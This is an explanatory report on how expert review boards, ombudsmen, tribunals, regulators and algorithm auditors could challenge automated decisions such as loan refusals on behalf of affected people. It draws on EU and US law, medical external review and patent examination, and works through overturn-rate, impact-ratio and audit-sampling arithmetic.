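# Expert Review Boards and Algorithm Auditors as Substitutes for Individual Challenges to AI Decisions

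## Challenging an automated decision, and who could do it instead

Expert review boards and algorithm auditors examine automated decisions, or the systems that produce them, on behalf of the people affected. Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies now use software to make many important decisions, and a person who loses out may have a legal right to challenge the decision but no way to show that it was wrong. An expert with training and access to the system could dispute the result for them.

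Contestation means challenging a decision before someone who has the power to change it. In recommendations for government agencies that automate decisions about individuals, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) define contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively. A complaints address that nobody with authority reads does not meet this definition.

A lender's model might decide 100,000 loan applications a year and refuse 30,000. One applicant it refuses has a steady income, but her file still lists a debt she repaid two years ago. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework and set out a procedure for contesting decisions. Under this procedure, the lender first tells her that it has refused the loan and that she can dispute the refusal. It gives its reasons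 and offers her a way to respond, for instance by sending proof of repayment. A reviewer then reconsiders the decision. Her challenge can succeed only if that reviewer has the power to grant the loan.

Reasons alone do not help the applicant much. Explaining a decision means describing how the system reached it, whereas contesting it means asking whether the decision-maker followed the relevant rules in this case, as Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Contestable Black Boxes*. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that explains a loan refusal by pointing to an applicant's age. That applicant would understand the explanation, but it would not justify the refusal under anti-discrimination law. The paper also distinguishes between contesting the input data, the algorithm and the decision. The stale debt is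 an error in the data, and the applicant has a fair chance of spotting it. She has almost no chance of spotting a fault in how the model weighs one kind of applicant against another.

### The legal base

In Europe the right to contest comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22(3) covers decisions that a system makes without human involvement and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, if she consented to the automation or a contract requires it. The company must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The refused loan is such a decision. But Lyons and colleagues report that official guidance treats the review as internal, so the lender reviews its own refusal, and doesn't settle how the lender should do this. Whether Article 22 applies is also debatable when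 a loan officer signs off on the model's recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice reduced this uncertainty in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI systems, lets a person ask the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers most of the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Credit scoring is on that list, according to *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The deployer must give an explanation but has no duty to reconsider the decision, so the wording does not fully support the view in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) that Article 86 extends contestation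 rights to decisions in which a human also took part. The explanation may still be a useful first step, and a manual from the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) describes it as often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or taking legal action.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI systems on the market. In the consolidated text, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, the authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work. The article does not require it to decide whether the applicant should have received her loan.

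The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and Articles 85 and 86 took effect then. Days earlier, the EU had amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) left both articles unchanged but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the duties that follow, to 2 December 2027. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect before then, though the amending text doesn't settle the point.

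An amendment to Article 111 could matter more to the lender's applicants. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private lender that launched its model in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation. The complaint route also has gaps. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its summary, only a few member states, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had told the Commission which body would act as their contact point.

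In the United States, the Constitution's guarantee of due process binds government, and Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* stresses that it requires notice people can understand and an opportunity to object. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about New York City cutting off welfare payments, the Supreme Court added that the opportunity to be heard must fit the person's capacities and circumstances, a passage Columbia University's *contestability and law* highlights. That requirement is hard to meet when the person cannot understand the system. Private lenders must instead follow statutes such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which applicants receive notice of an adverse decision and can dispute errors.

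### Why one applicant rarely succeeds

Most people never challenge an automated decision. Cost, time and ignorance of their rights keep them from going to court, as Lyons and colleagues note, and some US state agencies have failed to tell people that an algorithm had made decisions about them. Appealing to a private company can be just as hard. In a survey of 519 social media users that Lyons and colleagues cite, some platforms offered no review of their moderation decisions, and many of the 230 people who did appeal ran into trouble, such as missing instructions or no reply. If one in a hundred of the lender's refused applicants challenges the decision, the lender reviews 300 files and leaves the other 29,700 unreviewed.

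A single file also cannot show a pattern. If the model approves 70% of one group and 60% of another with equally good finances, each refused applicant in the second group sees only one refusal, with reasons that look ordinary. Finding the gap requires comparing the two groups. According to *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2023 because it could examine the hiring software's outputs across many applicants and see that the company was filtering out older ones.

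An applicant told she has an "insufficient credit history" cannot check how the model reached that conclusion or whether a different figure would have changed the outcome, and her lawyer usually cannot either. Companies often treat the details as trade secrets. Even with full disclosure, someone would have to reconstruct the decision. Aler Tubella and colleagues point out that this requires the inputs, the surrounding facts at the time, and the version of the model then in use. The model may have since learned from new data.

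Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 were resolved. Challengers succeeded in 1 of the 11 resolved cases where they got no evidence about the system, and in 101 of the 109 where they got at least some. Success meant a settlement of $50,000 or more, a judgment, an injunction or a regulator's formal finding. The gap almost certainly overstates the effect of evidence. Stewart coded every case alone, and counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about how the system behaved, which comes close to counting well-prepared cases as cases with evidence. Disputes that reach a court or regulator are also unusual, and Stewart attributes the difference largely to selection. The data fit the view that people without evidence lose, but we can't conclude from them that giving evidence to the lender's 30,000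 refused applicants would help many of them.

### Where the idea of expert proxies came from

In their 2013 book *Big Data*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier proposed a new profession of "algorithmists", trained in computer science, mathematics and statistics. They compared it with accountants and auditors, who became a profession to deal with financial information. External algorithmists would review the validity of predictions when a court or regulator required it. Internal ones would work inside the company making the predictions and be the first contact for people who felt harmed by them. The proposal therefore included two different jobs, checking the system and hearing individual complaints, and gave the second to a company employee.

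The EU adopted the GDPR three years later, and debate turned to what the law had left out. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued in 2017 that it contained no binding right to an explanation of a specific decision. Wachter called for a trusted third party, perhaps a regulator, with the power to scrutinise and audit algorithms. Such a body could examine a confidential model without publishing it, whether or not any particular applicant had the stamina to sue.

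In the United States, proposals for regulating AI concentrated on oversight of whole systems. Kaminski and Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should also have an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, though they did not oppose audits. Kaminski had already argued in *Binary Governance* (2019) that the GDPR combines individual rights with system-wide governance, and that those rights can help make such governance legitimate where the public has little say in it.

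A more practical reason to keep the individual challenge is that, as Landau and colleagues note, a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. Suppose the applicant's repaid debt still counts against her because the lender imports thousands of out-of-date records from the same supplier. An audit that compares approval rates between groups could miss this fault, because it may affect every group about equally. Her letter with proof of repayment could reveal it quickly, provided someone at the lender asks why the record was wrong.

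### Four proxies and five questions

An expert proxy is a specialist or body that examines a decision or system in the affected person's place. There are four common candidates. An auditor tests a system against a stated standard, usually across many decisions. An ombudsman is an independent official who investigates complaints and usually recommends a remedy but cannot order one. A technical tribunal decides disputes and has members trained in the technical field. A regulator may have legal power to enter the company and inspect the model.

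Stewart lists five ways a challenge can break down. The person may get no reasons, get reasons she cannot test, have evidence but nowhere to take it, find a forum with no clear criteria, or win and see nothing change. All five can still happen when an expert takes over the challenge, so each arrangement needs answers to five matching questions: who starts the review, what the expert sees, what standard the expert applies, what remedy follows, and what the person is told. For the lender, typical answers would look like this.

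| Proxy | Who starts the review | What the expert sees | Standard | Remedy | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The lender, or a law that requires an audit | Results for many applications, sometimes the model | A stated test, such as a maximum gap in approval rates | A report; the lender may change the model | Usually nothing about her own refusal |
| Ombudsman | The applicant | Her file and the lender's replies | Law and fair practice | Usually a recommendation | A finding on her complaint |
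| Technical tribunal | The applicant | Evidence from both sides | Law, applied by members who understand the technical evidence | A binding decision | A decision with reasons |
| Regulator with model access | The regulator, sometimes after a complaint | Records, premises and the model | The statute it enforces | Orders and fines | Often only what the regulator publishes |

Article 75a of the AI Act, which the Omnibus added, allows the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) to order access to a system and explanations of it, inspect premises, copy records, and appoint independent outside experts and auditors. It may act on an Article 85 complaint. Few bodies have stronger powers to examine a commercial AI system. But the new articles in the Council of the EU text give the company under investigation, and not the complainant, a right to see the file. The Office publishes its final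 decisions against companies, which the complainant could read. The lender's model would probably fall outside the Office's reach, leaving the national authority to deal with the lender, because the Office's exclusive powers mainly cover systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms.

### Deciding her case or examining the system

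The table does not distinguish appeals, which can change the result in one case, from audits, which can change the algorithm for everybody. This difference matters more than the choice of institution. Dignum and colleagues, who make the distinction, have the affected person bring the appeal and a third party carry out the audit. An expert who decides an applicant's case takes over something the applicant could in principle have done herself, if she had the knowledge and the evidence, whereas examining the whole system was never her job.

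An individual challenge or an audit can succeed without solving the problem the other addresses. A tribunal might order a lender to reconsider an applicant using her correct debt record, but the model would still refuse the next person whose file contains the same mistake. An auditor might persuade the lender to repair the model, but that wouldn't help her unless the lender also reopened old refusals. Ombudsmen and regulators can address individual cases or wider faults. An ombudsman who receives forty similar complaints may investigate their cause, and a regulator may pursue a single egregious refusal.

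Institutions have a financial incentive to replace appeals with audits, because the work of deciding appeals grows with the number of people who appeal. A lender that reviews 300 appeals would have to review 30,000 if every refused applicant appealed, while one audit can cover all 100,000 of its decisions. But an applicant who appeals is asking whether the lender was right to refuse her, and an auditor can find the model acceptable overall without opening her file.

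## Medical review boards and patent examiners: experts who decide single cases

Health insurance and patent law have long relied on experts to judge individual cases. In the United States, an independent doctor can reconsider an insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment. A patent examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent, and a panel of technically trained judges can cancel the patent later if a competitor objects. Both systems predate AI decisions and have handled very large numbers of cases.

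### From a refused treatment to an independent doctor

Many insurers require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before giving an expensive treatment. The insurer's staff compare the request with its coverage criteria, increasingly with the help of software, and sometimes refuse it. The patient or her doctor can then ask the insurer to reconsider through an internal appeal. If the insurer refuses again, the patient may be able to seek external review by a doctor outside the company.

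The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires most private health plans to offer external review when they refuse to cover a treatment based on a medical judgement, for example that it is unnecessary or experimental. A patient whose policy excludes the treatment generally cannot get a review. An independent review organisation, a firm that supplies doctors for this work, assigns a reviewer with no stake in the outcome. The reviewer reads the medical records, the insurer's reasons and anything the patient adds, and decides the case afresh, usually within 45 days. The insurer must comply with the decision.

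The California Department of Managed Health Care's *2024 Annual Report* describes the state's own version. A member first files a grievance with her health plan. If the plan has not satisfied her within 30 days, or sooner in an emergency, she can ask the department for a free independent medical review. If the doctors side with her, the plan must promptly provide the treatment. The department publishes a summary of every decision. For the patient, this comes close to a full substitute for arguing the case herself, because an expert reads her records and a favourable decision gets her the treatment.

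Medicare Advantage is the privately run part of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. When one of its insurers upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so the patient does not have to ask for one, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients have no such automatic review in Medicaid managed care, the privately run part of the programme for people on low incomes, or in the plans that individuals buy on the Affordable Care Act's Marketplaces.

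### How often patients appeal, and how often they win

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to federal data analyzed in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones they reconsidered. The share of challenged decisions that a reviewer reverses is the overturn rate. For 2025, KFF has figures only from the largest insurers, with overturn rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in Marketplace plans. The 2025 method differs from the 2024 one, so we can't tell whether the Medicare Advantage rate really fell.

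The rates also vary widely by programme and treatment. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers cases in which plans sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov refused to pay for treatment that patients had already received.

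| Programme and decision | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | HHS OIG |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | KFF |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% | KFF |

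In all four rows, the insurer or a contractor working for Medicare reviewed the refusal. Few patients reach an independent doctor. HealthCare.gov enrollees took at least 5,881 claims to external review in 2024, about 4% of the refusals that insurers had upheld. Gaps in the federal data kept KFF from calculating how many they won. In a 2023 survey, only 34% of Marketplace enrollees knew they had a right to an external appeal.

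California reports results for its two independent medical review systems, and they differ sharply. The California Department of Managed Health Care closed 5,204 reviews in 2024, and about 73% of the members who requested a review received the treatment they sought. That figure could include cases where the plan reversed its refusal before the doctors ruled. In the state's separate system for injured workers, reviewers issued 152,351 decision letters in 2025 and overturned 10.2% of refusals, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *DIR, DWC releases Independent Medical Review (IMR) report for 2025* (2026).

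Both systems use independent medical reviewers, so the gap probably has more to do with who appeals and what standard applies. About 5,000 reviews among 30 million health plan members suggest that only people with strong cases or unusual persistence reach review. Injured workers and their lawyers seem to request it much more routinely. The reviewers in workers' cases also rely mainly on a published treatment schedule, which insurers can apply when deciding what to refuse.

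An insurer may also reverse a refusal for reasons unrelated to whether it was right. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* raises the possibility that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to grant those it receives, because being overruled by an independent reviewer would lower the plan's star rating, the quality score that Medicare publishes. KFF also reports HHS OIG's suggestion that automatic outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at their own refusals and may help explain why they reverse more of them than Marketplace insurers do. If so, independent reviewers also influence many cases that never reach them.

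### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal a refusal when they have a strong case, so the refusals patients appeal probably differ from the ones they accept. An overturn rate of 80.7% therefore does not imply that insurers get about four in five of all refusals wrong.

The 2024 Medicare Advantage figures show that the reversal rate on appeal is weak evidence of the error rate for all refusals. Only 11.5% of refusals were appealed, and 80.7% of those were reversed. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, appeals exposed mistakes in 9.3% of all refusals (0.115 × 0.807). Anywhere from none to all of the 88.5% that nobody appealed could also be mistakes, so the error rate for all refusals could be anywhere between about 9% and 98%. Even the lower end may be too high, since some reversals happen because the doctor sent in a missing document,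 and the insurer may have decided correctly on the file it had.

A 2023 lawsuit made this mistake when the estates of two patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool its subsidiary naviHealth used to forecast how long patients would need nursing care. Their complaint inferred a 90% error rate from the share of refusals that patients had overturned. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. In the HHS OIG data, naviHealth refused 14% of the nursing admissions it handled, and insurers reversed 97% of the refusals that patients appealed. That is good evidence that something was wrong with the appealed refusals, but we can't infer from it how many of the others were wrong.

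To learn the error rate, experts have to check a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this for 15 of the largest insurers. The office sampled 250 refusals of prior authorisation from the first week of June 2019, of which 247 qualified for the study. Specialists in Medicare's coverage rules checked every file. If a case depended on medical need, a doctor also read the records. If that doctor thought the treatment was necessary or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three doctors discussed the case until they agreed.

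The reviewers concluded that 13% of the refusals met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved the treatment. Earlier work by the same office found that insurers had overturned about 75% of appealed refusals in 2014–16. The years differ, but using the overturn rate as an estimate of the error rate would have overstated it nearly sixfold. Given the sample size, the 13% is uncertain by a few percentage points. It might also be slightly low, because one doctor could confirm a refusal, while it took three to find a refusal mistaken.

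Every wrongful refusal in the sample that a patient or doctor appealed ended in approval. But when HHS OIG asked for the files three months later, roughly three in four wrongful refusals still stood. Wrongful refusals made up 13% of all refusals, and those that insurers had reversed made up only 3%.

Suppose the lender from the earlier example reviews 300 appeals and reverses 240 of them. Its overturn rate is 80%, but the true number of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 240 to 29,940. Experts who read 500 randomly chosen refused files could estimate the share of wrongful refusals to within a few percentage points. They would also need to agree on what makes a refusal wrong, without a rulebook like the one the Medicare reviewers had.

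Careful review of one file can expose an error that affects other cases. In one payment dispute that HHS OIG examined, the insurer's software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapist's practice, so the practice appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer found the error only after the inspector general asked for the file. It then reported that the same error might have affected 163 other payment requests.

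### Patent examiners and rational ignorance

A patent gives its owner the right to stop other people from using an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. The people it would exclude rarely know about the application, and few would have the expertise to object if they did. The examiner tests the application on their behalf.

A patent examiner has training in a relevant branch of science or engineering. She reads the application's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover, and searches earlier patents and publications (the prior art) to decide whether the invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to an ordinary practitioner in the field. If she rejects a claim, she must explain why in writing and cite the documents she relied on. The applicant can argue back or narrow the claim, and the exchange often takes several rounds. An applicant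 who still disagrees can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the US patent office. The average wait for such an appeal fell from about 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine months in April 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026).

An examiner spends about 19 hours on all of this on average, spread over two or three years. The law professors Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, who use that figure in a 2017 study, tested the effect of having less time. When the office promotes examiners, it gives them fewer hours per application. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions and found that the examiners searched less and granted more patents as their hours fell, and that the extra patents were of below-average quality. Rejecting a claim takes work, so an examiner in a hurry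 tends to grant it. A hurried reviewer at the lender would probably err in the other direction, because confirming the model's refusal is easier.

Nineteen hours may be too few to find the best evidence against an invention. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argued in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) that the office is nevertheless right not to look much harder. "Rational ignorance" is an economist's term for leaving a question unexamined because the answer would cost more than it is worth. Lemley estimated that at most about 2% of patents ever lead to a lawsuit and fewer than 0.2% go to trial. Most of the others earn their owners little and block nobody, so it is cheaper to examine every application quickly and let courts carefully examine the few patents that are disputed.

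Lemley's calculation depended on several quantities that nobody had measured at the time, including how many bad patents extra hours of examination would prevent. Frakes and Wasserman returned to it with examiner data in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) and reached the opposite conclusion, estimating that more time per application would save more in later disputes than it cost. They still accept his more general point that the right amount of checking depends on how much a mistake costs later.

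Lemley's reasoning fits loan refusals less well than patents. It works for patents because a valuable patent attracts a wealthy opponent. A lender could let the model decide all 100,000 applications at low cost and have human experts review only the few refusals that applicants contest. But the applicants whom a refusal hurts most may have the least time and money to contest it, so the experts could easily spend their time on less harmful refusals.

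### When a competitor challenges the patent

The America Invents Act of 2011 gave competitors a cheaper way than a lawsuit to challenge a patent. Under inter partes review, anyone except the patent's owner can ask the Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel claims because earlier patents or publications show that the invention was not new or was obvious. The Patent Office opens a review only if the petition has a reasonable chance of defeating at least one claim, and its Director can still decline. Three judges with legal and technical training hear both sides and normally decide within a year. The loser can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

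In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the board issued 387 final decisions, according to JD Supra's *Trial Statistics Trends at the PTAB*. It found every challenged claim invalid in 250 of them (65%), some in 75 and none in 62. Over the next six months it issued 244 final decisions and found every challenged claim invalid in 149 (61%), according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026). Like the medical overturn rates, these are not error rates, because the cases are not a random sample of the more than 300,000 patents the office grants each year. Challengers pick patents that look weak and valuable, and the office turns away the weaker petitions before any judge decides them.

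The office has turned away far more petitions since 2025. IPWatchdog reports that it accepted about 65% in October 2024 and about 37% in February 2026. Much of the change came from the Director's discretion rather than from the judges. In fiscal 2025 the board accepted 66% of the petitions it ruled on itself, but judging by the JD Supra figures, the Director turned away about 300 others, which brought the overall rate down to 50%. Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report* explains that John Squires, who became Director in September 2025, took over the decision to open reviews and proposed a rule that would limit challenges to patents that have already survived one. He has generally announced his decisions on whether to open reviews in short notices without detailed reasons.

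Courts may not be able to do much about this. A November 2025 Federal Circuit ruling, *In re Motorola Solutions*, suggests that judges will leave the Director's choice alone, according to Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2026). Unified Patents files challenges for its member companies, so it has an interest in keeping reviews easy to obtain, but the statute does make the decision on whether to open a review final and not open to appeal. Challengers seem to be changing their approach in response. They filed only 395 petitions in the nine months to June 2026, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026). For two quarters running they have made more requests for ex parte reexamination, a procedure in which an examiner looks at the patent again and the challenger plays little further part.

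The board's judges are presumably as expert as they were in 2024, and they still cancel most of the claims that reach them. But far fewer challengers reach them, because one official changed the conditions for getting a case heard. Anyone designing an expert tribunal for loan refusals would have to decide who chooses which cases it hears, and whether that person must give reasons.

### Technical judges at the European Patent Office

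The European Patent Office grants patents that can take effect in about 40 countries. For nine months after a grant, anyone can oppose the patent. A panel of examiners decides the opposition, and the loser can appeal to one of the office's Boards of Appeal. The boards also hear appeals from applicants whose patents the office refused. A board normally has two technically qualified members and one lawyer. In a dispute over a new polymer, both technical members would typically have a background in chemistry or a closely related field.

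In court, by contrast, a judge without scientific training usually hears expert witnesses whom the parties have paid. A board's technical members, who vote on the result, can read the earlier publications themselves and notice when an argument is scientifically implausible. The risk is that a member might rely on something that neither side has seen or can question. The European Patent Convention, the treaty that created the office, limits this risk by allowing boards to decide only on grounds and evidence that the parties have had a chance to comment on. Boards also publish their reasons.

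The members serve five-year terms, take no instructions and cannot hear a case in which they took part earlier. Several companies still complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the boards belong to the organisation whose decisions they review, but the court rejected their cases as inadmissible in 2022. No outside court hears ordinary appeals from the boards, although an Enlarged Board can reopen a case over a serious procedural defect. A company whose patent a board revokes therefore usually loses it for good, whereas an opponent who loses can try again in national courts or, since 2023, in the Unified Patent Court.

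A loan tribunal set up this way might seat two credit-risk specialists and a lawyer. It would probably do well on a disputed file like the one with the repaid debt. It might not judge the AI model's reasoning any better than a single loan officer could, because the specialists would need to see more than the applicant's file.

### Would the same delegation work for loans?

Delegation to experts in medicine and patents has relied on a reviewer who is a peer of the original decision-maker, a written standard, stated reasons, an opponent with a motive to challenge the decision, and a court that can review the result. The lender's applicants already have some of these safeguards, and the lender or the law could supply others.

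An insurer's medical director and an outside doctor have similar training, so each can follow the other's reasoning. An experienced loan officer can read an applicant's file in the same way and would probably spot the repaid debt. But she could not follow the model, which might combine several hundred figures in ways no loan officer would. The model might also predict defaults better than she does, in which case overruling it on an accurate file would make lending decisions worse.

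The lack of a published standard is a more serious obstacle. Reviewers of injured workers' claims in California issue five times as many decisions a year as the lender issues refusals, and they take an average of six to seven days once they have the records, so a lender could in principle run a similar review. But those reviewers work from a published schedule of treatments, and there is no comparable document for deciding who deserves a loan.

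Even in medicine, a written standard leaves room for dispute. One Medicare Advantage insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old patient with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rules contain no such limit, and the HHS OIG panel judged the walker necessary. Another insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first. Medicare has no general rule requiring other tests before a CT scan, but the government's guidance on insurers' own criteria was too vague for the inspector general to tell whether the insurer had broken it. The government has since tightened the standard with a federal rule that, according to KFF, has required insurers to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare since 2024.

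A reviewer of a loan decision can use written law and company policy to check whether the data were accurate, whether the lender followed its own policy, and whether it used a factor that discrimination law forbids. But suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 8%, and the model puts an applicant at 9%. The reviewer has no written standard for judging whether 9% was the right figure. She can't check it against the outcome either, because an applicant who is refused the loan has no chance to repay it.

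Reasons would help a refused borrower only if they gave her something to test. A patent examiner who rejects an invention as already known has to name the earlier document that describes it, and the applicant can read that document and respond. "Insufficient credit history" gives the borrower nothing similar to test, and even a list of the factors that lowered her score would explain the refusal without justifying it. The lender could instead make its human reviewers write down why they upheld each refusal. A later reviewer could then examine that reasoning, and a supervisor would notice if the same sentence appeared on 200 files.

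A motivated opponent may be the hardest thing to replace. Companies spend several hundred thousand dollars on a patent challenge because the patent threatens something worth far more. But they act in their own interest, and when they settle, the patent usually stays in force against everyone else. According to USPTO figures, 111 of the 875 petitions that ended between October 2025 and March 2026 ended in a settlement. A patient has a better ally in her own doctor, who knows the medicine, holds the records and often gets paid only if the insurer gives way. That combination probably explains much of the success of medical appeals.

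A refused borrower usually has nobody in that position. A mortgage broker who loses a commission might take up her case, but for a personal loan of a few thousand euros, trying another lender often makes more sense. If that lender buys its data from the same supplier, it will see the same repaid debt and may refuse her too.

Courts can review the lender's decisions, but mostly to enforce data protection and discrimination law, and they seldom tell a private company to whom it must lend. A patient in Medicare Advantage can appeal from the independent reviewer to an administrative judge and eventually, if enough money is at stake, to a federal court. The borrower has no independent reviewer to turn to before going to court, and a lawsuit would usually cost more than the loan is worth. Medicare Advantage insurers know that an outsider will see every refusal they uphold on appeal, while the lender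 can expect almost nobody to look at the appeals it rejects.

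## What an audit of the whole system says about one person's case

An auditor can examine a lender's decisions without waiting for an applicant to appeal. What the auditor measures and which files she samples determine how much the audit helps an applicant the lender has already refused.

### The steps of an audit

An audit compares what a system does with what it ought to do, so the auditor first chooses a standard. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews audit schemes in fields from finance to nursing homes and recommends a narrow question, preferably one drawn from existing law. For example, an auditor can test whether an advertising platform breaks a particular part of the Fair Housing Act, while "Is there bias?" is too vague.

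The standard also determines what the auditor will miss. Until 2019, the US standards agency NIST regularly tested facial recognition software without comparing demographic groups, so for years it overlooked that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

She then collects either all the cases, usually past decisions, or a random sample of them. For each one she needs the data the model received and its decision. To compare groups she also needs each applicant's sex or ethnicity. She measures how far the results depart from the standard and writes a report, and the lender should correct whatever she found. Somebody then has to check the correction. Raji and colleagues note that it took repeated audits to show that Facebook was still discriminating in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

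### The impact ratio

Auditors often compare groups using one number, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose the lender approves 40% of men and 30% of women who apply for its loan for first-time borrowers. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. This four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb and does not bind lenders, but by that measure 0.75 would be a reason to investigate. The lender would reach 0.8 by approving 32% of women.

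The ratio depends heavily on the lender's overall approval rate. If the lender approved 70% of men and 60% of women, the gap would still be ten percentage points, but the ratio would be 0.86 and the lender would pass, even though it would be refusing women a third more often than men.

Even a perfect impact ratio doesn't mean that the decisions are right. Say 50,000 men and 50,000 women apply in a year, and 35,000 people in each group qualify under the lender's own policy. The model approves 35,000 men and 35,000 women, so both approval rates are 70% and the impact ratio is 1. But in each group it has refused 500 people who qualified and approved 500 who did not, for a total of 2,000 wrong decisions among 100,000. The 1,000 applicants it wrongly refused are about one in thirty of all refusals, and they could not tell from the impact ratio that their refusals were wrong.

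An auditor could count those errors only if she knew the right answer for each file, which she seldom does for a loan refusal.

### Faults too rare for a sample

A random sample large enough to measure a common error will usually miss a rare one. Suppose the out-of-date debt record affects 1 applicant in 10,000, or ten people a year. The chance that a randomly drawn file is free of the fault is 0.9999, and the chance that *n* files are all free of it is 0.9999ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one faulty file is therefore 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

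If one file in 10,000 is faulty, an auditor who samples 1,000 files has about a 9.5% chance of drawing at least one faulty file. To have a 95% chance, she needs about 30,000 files, which would take one person roughly four years at fifteen minutes each. (About 26,000 are enough if she draws from a fixed pool of 100,000 applications that contains exactly ten faulty ones.) If all ten faults led to refusals, she could read only refusals and have the same chance with about 9,000 files. She would still have to recognise the fault, and if a file lists a debt that has already been repaid, she could not tell unless somebody asked the creditor.

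The applicant, by contrast, starts with the faulty file and already knows what is wrong with it. One letter is enough if one of the ten people sends it, and the same arithmetic gives the chance that one of them will.

| How the fault might come to light | Chance that at least one faulty case turns up |
|---|---|
| Auditor reads 1,000 random files | 9.5% |
| Auditor reads 10,000 random files | 63% |
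| Auditor reads 30,000 random files | 95% |
| Each of the ten has a 1% chance of complaining | 9.6% |
| Each of the ten has a 10% chance of complaining | 65% |
| Each of the ten has a 26% chance of complaining | 95% |

If only one refused applicant in a hundred complains, complaints are about as likely to expose this fault as a random sample of 1,000 files. They are much more likely to expose it if complaining is even moderately common. A complaint also shows the auditor where to look. Once one applicant has proved that a supplier's record was out of date, the auditor can pull every file that contains that supplier's data instead of choosing files at random.

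### New York's compulsory audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to make companies commission audits of commercial decision software. Its Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and began to apply in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and notify candidates that they use the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

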